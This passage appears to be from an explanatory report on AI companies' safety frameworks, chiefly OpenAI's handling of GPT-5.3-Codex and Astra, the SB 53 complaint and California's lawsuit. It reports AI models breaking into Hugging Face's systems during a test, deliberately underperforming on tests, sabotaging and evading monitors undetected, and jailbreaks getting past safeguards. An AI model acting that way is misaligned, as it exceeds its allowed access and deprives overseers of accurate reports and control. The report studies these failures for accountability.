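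OpenAI did not cite the clause when it released GPT-5.3-Codex or Astra. But its Safety Advisory Group considers other companies' releases whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's release could influence a decision without the public announcement that the clause requires.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report, states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out. Earlier models had each fallen short on at least one of three sets of tests, and this one passed all three. It completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

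OpenAI judged its safeguards against misuse sufficient, even though testers had found six jailbreaks that consistently got past one of them. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI reasoned that users who got through would still be monitored and could lose their accounts, and that it could fix the jailbreaks after release. That reasoning may be right, but a reader of the framework could not have predicted whether this result would count as a pass.

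The public dispute was over the safeguards against misalignment. The framework's table of thresholds lists each risk beside the required safeguards. In the risk column, OpenAI wrote that a High cybersecurity model could escape its technical controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause severe harm, without human direction. In the safeguards column, OpenAI required protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment and did not mention autonomy.

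OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both abilities, and that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

Parts of the framework support OpenAI's reading. The safeguards presumably exist to counter the risk described beside them, and a separate table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a response to long-range autonomy. But an appendix includes a lack of autonomy, demonstrated by autonomy tests, among the arguments OpenAI could make that its protection against misalignment is adequate. This suggests that OpenAI had to make that argument in a safeguards report and could not use it to skip the report.

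OpenAI would have struggled to make the argument well. It admitted that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also applied different burdens of proof, treating the model as High because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because it hadn't seen enough evidence of it. Anthropic was similarly less cautious about AI research than about biology that month.

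OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact. It conceded that this would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment, because such monitoring can't stop harm as it happens. The research organization Apollo Research found that the model rarely deceived people but was very good at sabotage when told to attempt it, scoring 0.88 out of 1. The low rate of deception is reassuring, but Apollo also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests.

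### The complaint under California's SB 53

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the law requires major AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may write whatever framework they like but may not mislead the public about whether they comply. Violations could cost millions of dollars.

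The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. OpenAI had time to do so, since Coulton (2025) had reported in *OpenAI* two months earlier that the company was already planning as though new models could be High. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied and that internal experts had confirmed the model lacked autonomy.

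No court or regulator has publicly ruled on the complaint. The state attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, and named it as its framework under SB 53. The document's highest cybersecurity tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word but omits the promise to halt development. It instead sets a looser condition, allowing development to continue where the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework is still "the foundation" of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires.

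OpenAI has an ordinary reason for a separate document, which also has to satisfy the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But if OpenAI breaks the promise to halt, California will now find it harder to punish the company for not following its framework. The ban on misleading statements might still apply.

### A break-in during a test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

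Several outsiders asked whether the unreleased model had reached the Critical threshold, which would have required a halt. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the model had reached it on a plain reading of the definition. But he also saw room for dispute, because the definition requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels" and the break-in might not have involved the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report after its review.

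The break-in is also relevant to the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. The models involved reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could hardly justify omitting misalignment safeguards by saying they lacked autonomy. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, it already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them to this internal test. The incident shows that internal use was a real danger and that OpenAI's monitoring was incomplete, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its rules in February, when it was using a weaker model.

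### From warning to release in 27 days

OpenAI soon faced the same question about Astra, which it said had not taken part in the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announces that it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, and pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Discloses a two-week pause in training its latest models, with its largest planned training run still on hold |
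| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Declares Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, the day after it reached its conclusion. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Fortune (2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of its AI development over safety.

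*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet and began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

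OpenAI had stronger evidence of Astra's abilities by the time it declared the model Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity features.

### Whether OpenAI halted development

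OpenAI slowed the development of Astra but did not halt it. On 7 August it stopped only the internal work that did not meet the new security rules. By 18 August some Astra training and testing was running, but many other tasks were still on hold. OpenAI held back the large run until 28 August, but that run was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI did not have to restart it before releasing the current one. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

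The promise to halt has two weaknesses that make it hard to say whether OpenAI broke it. The first is that it's unclear when the promise takes effect. If it takes effect with a formal declaration, it never applied, because OpenAI declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient on the same day. A company could always avoid a halt this way by finishing its safeguards before its assessment. If the promise takes effect when the company can't rule out Critical, the standard OpenAI used for High in February, development should have stopped on 7 August.

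The other weakness is that OpenAI promised to halt only until it had "specified" safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and a company can specify safeguards much faster than it can build them. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI did require working safeguards during development, but it appears to have published no separate Critical standard. *Path to Astra* comes closest. It describes protections against two dangers, malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model, but sets no pass mark for either.

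In the terms used for Anthropic, OpenAI judged that Astra had crossed the threshold and then narrowed the measures this required. Anyone who had read "halt further development" literally would have expected a stronger response.

### The case that the gate worked

A defender of OpenAI would point out that the company detected the danger itself, announced it promptly and made large sacrifices that no regulator had required. The safeguards also improved. On tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. When OpenAI simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

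OpenAI voluntarily made a new product less useful by limiting access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools. It told Axios that the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). A total halt might have been worse for safety, since some of the work that continued was testing. OpenAI also moved its safety research to the new secure systems before other projects.

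It is less clear that the framework caused these responses. OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face break-in, which would have embarrassed the company into tightening security whatever its framework required. The delay to Astra also cannot be measured, because OpenAI had not announced a release date. The threshold probably did influence the extra monitoring of Astra, which OpenAI introduced as soon as it could no longer rule out Critical capability.

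### The case that OpenAI marked its own test

A critic would reply that OpenAI decided what counted as adequate protection after it had the dangerous model, and then judged that its own safeguards were adequate. The hospital's vendor would be in the same position if it could choose the permitted error gap after retraining the triage tool.

Some of the results also leave room for doubt. With a refusal rate of 91.5%, someone who tried ten different tricks would get past the model's refusals 59% of the time, if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success. OpenAI's other layers of defense would then have to catch the attacker. The simulated break-in is good evidence that the same incident won't recur, but weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

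OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported the most troubling result, that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI's other tests found Astra better behaved than Sol. But monitoring was one of the main safeguards that justified the release, and it is least reliable against a model that is trying to avoid it.

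According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which did the assessments, in July. OpenAI denied this.

There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI did more than it would have without any threshold or incident. The evidence that Astra was safe enough to release is weaker, because almost all the public evidence comes from OpenAI.

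### The promised rewrite and California's lawsuit

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. On 18 August the company promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite in progress.

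OpenAI appears not to have released the new version of its framework by early December. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it contains, tests and monitors models from research to release, but this seems to describe the company's practices rather than replace the framework. Until the framework is replaced, its promise to halt still applies and what that promise requires remains unclear, so OpenAI's next Critical model may lead to the same argument.

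Outside checks have increased since Astra's release. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Like METR's work at Anthropic, it depends on the developer's consent.

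California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and issued a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In mid-November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit also alleges that the company is a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). No court has tested these allegations. If the case goes ahead, a judge may have to examine internal safeguards that only OpenAI has assessed so far.

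### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies faced no penalty for missing the deadline, and some published nothing in time.

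Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline by publishing a draft on 10 February 2025. The draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing, and the company promised a revised version within three months. It released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, in July, and published the framework on 20 August, more than three months late. The draft is a good example of minimal evidence because it covered no existing model, so xAI could publish it on time without changing the products it was selling.

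The August version included a numerical pass mark, which is rare in these frameworks. One of xAI's conditions for release was that a model should lie less than half the time on a test of whether it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Anyone with the test can check this, which is an advantage over "sufficiently minimize," but a model that lied 49% of the time would still pass.

Google DeepMind published its first framework shortly before the Seoul summit and revised it in February and September 2025. It sets early-warning alerts below its thresholds so that it has time to prepare before a model crosses one. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for cybersecurity, but Google concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google added safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI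 was still building its safeguards when it found that Astra might be Critical, a problem that early alerts address.

Google was slower to publish its evidence, releasing a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after it gave the public access to the model in March 2025. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them. It had labelled that version experimental, but the label doesn't settle whether Google broke its commitments, because the public could already use the model.

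A week before the Paris summit, Meta published its framework, in which it promised to stop developing any model that reached its critical level. It defined that level by whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous model could stay below the threshold if a rival's model was already just as dangerous. Unlike OpenAI's clause, Meta's framework does not require a public announcement when this happens.
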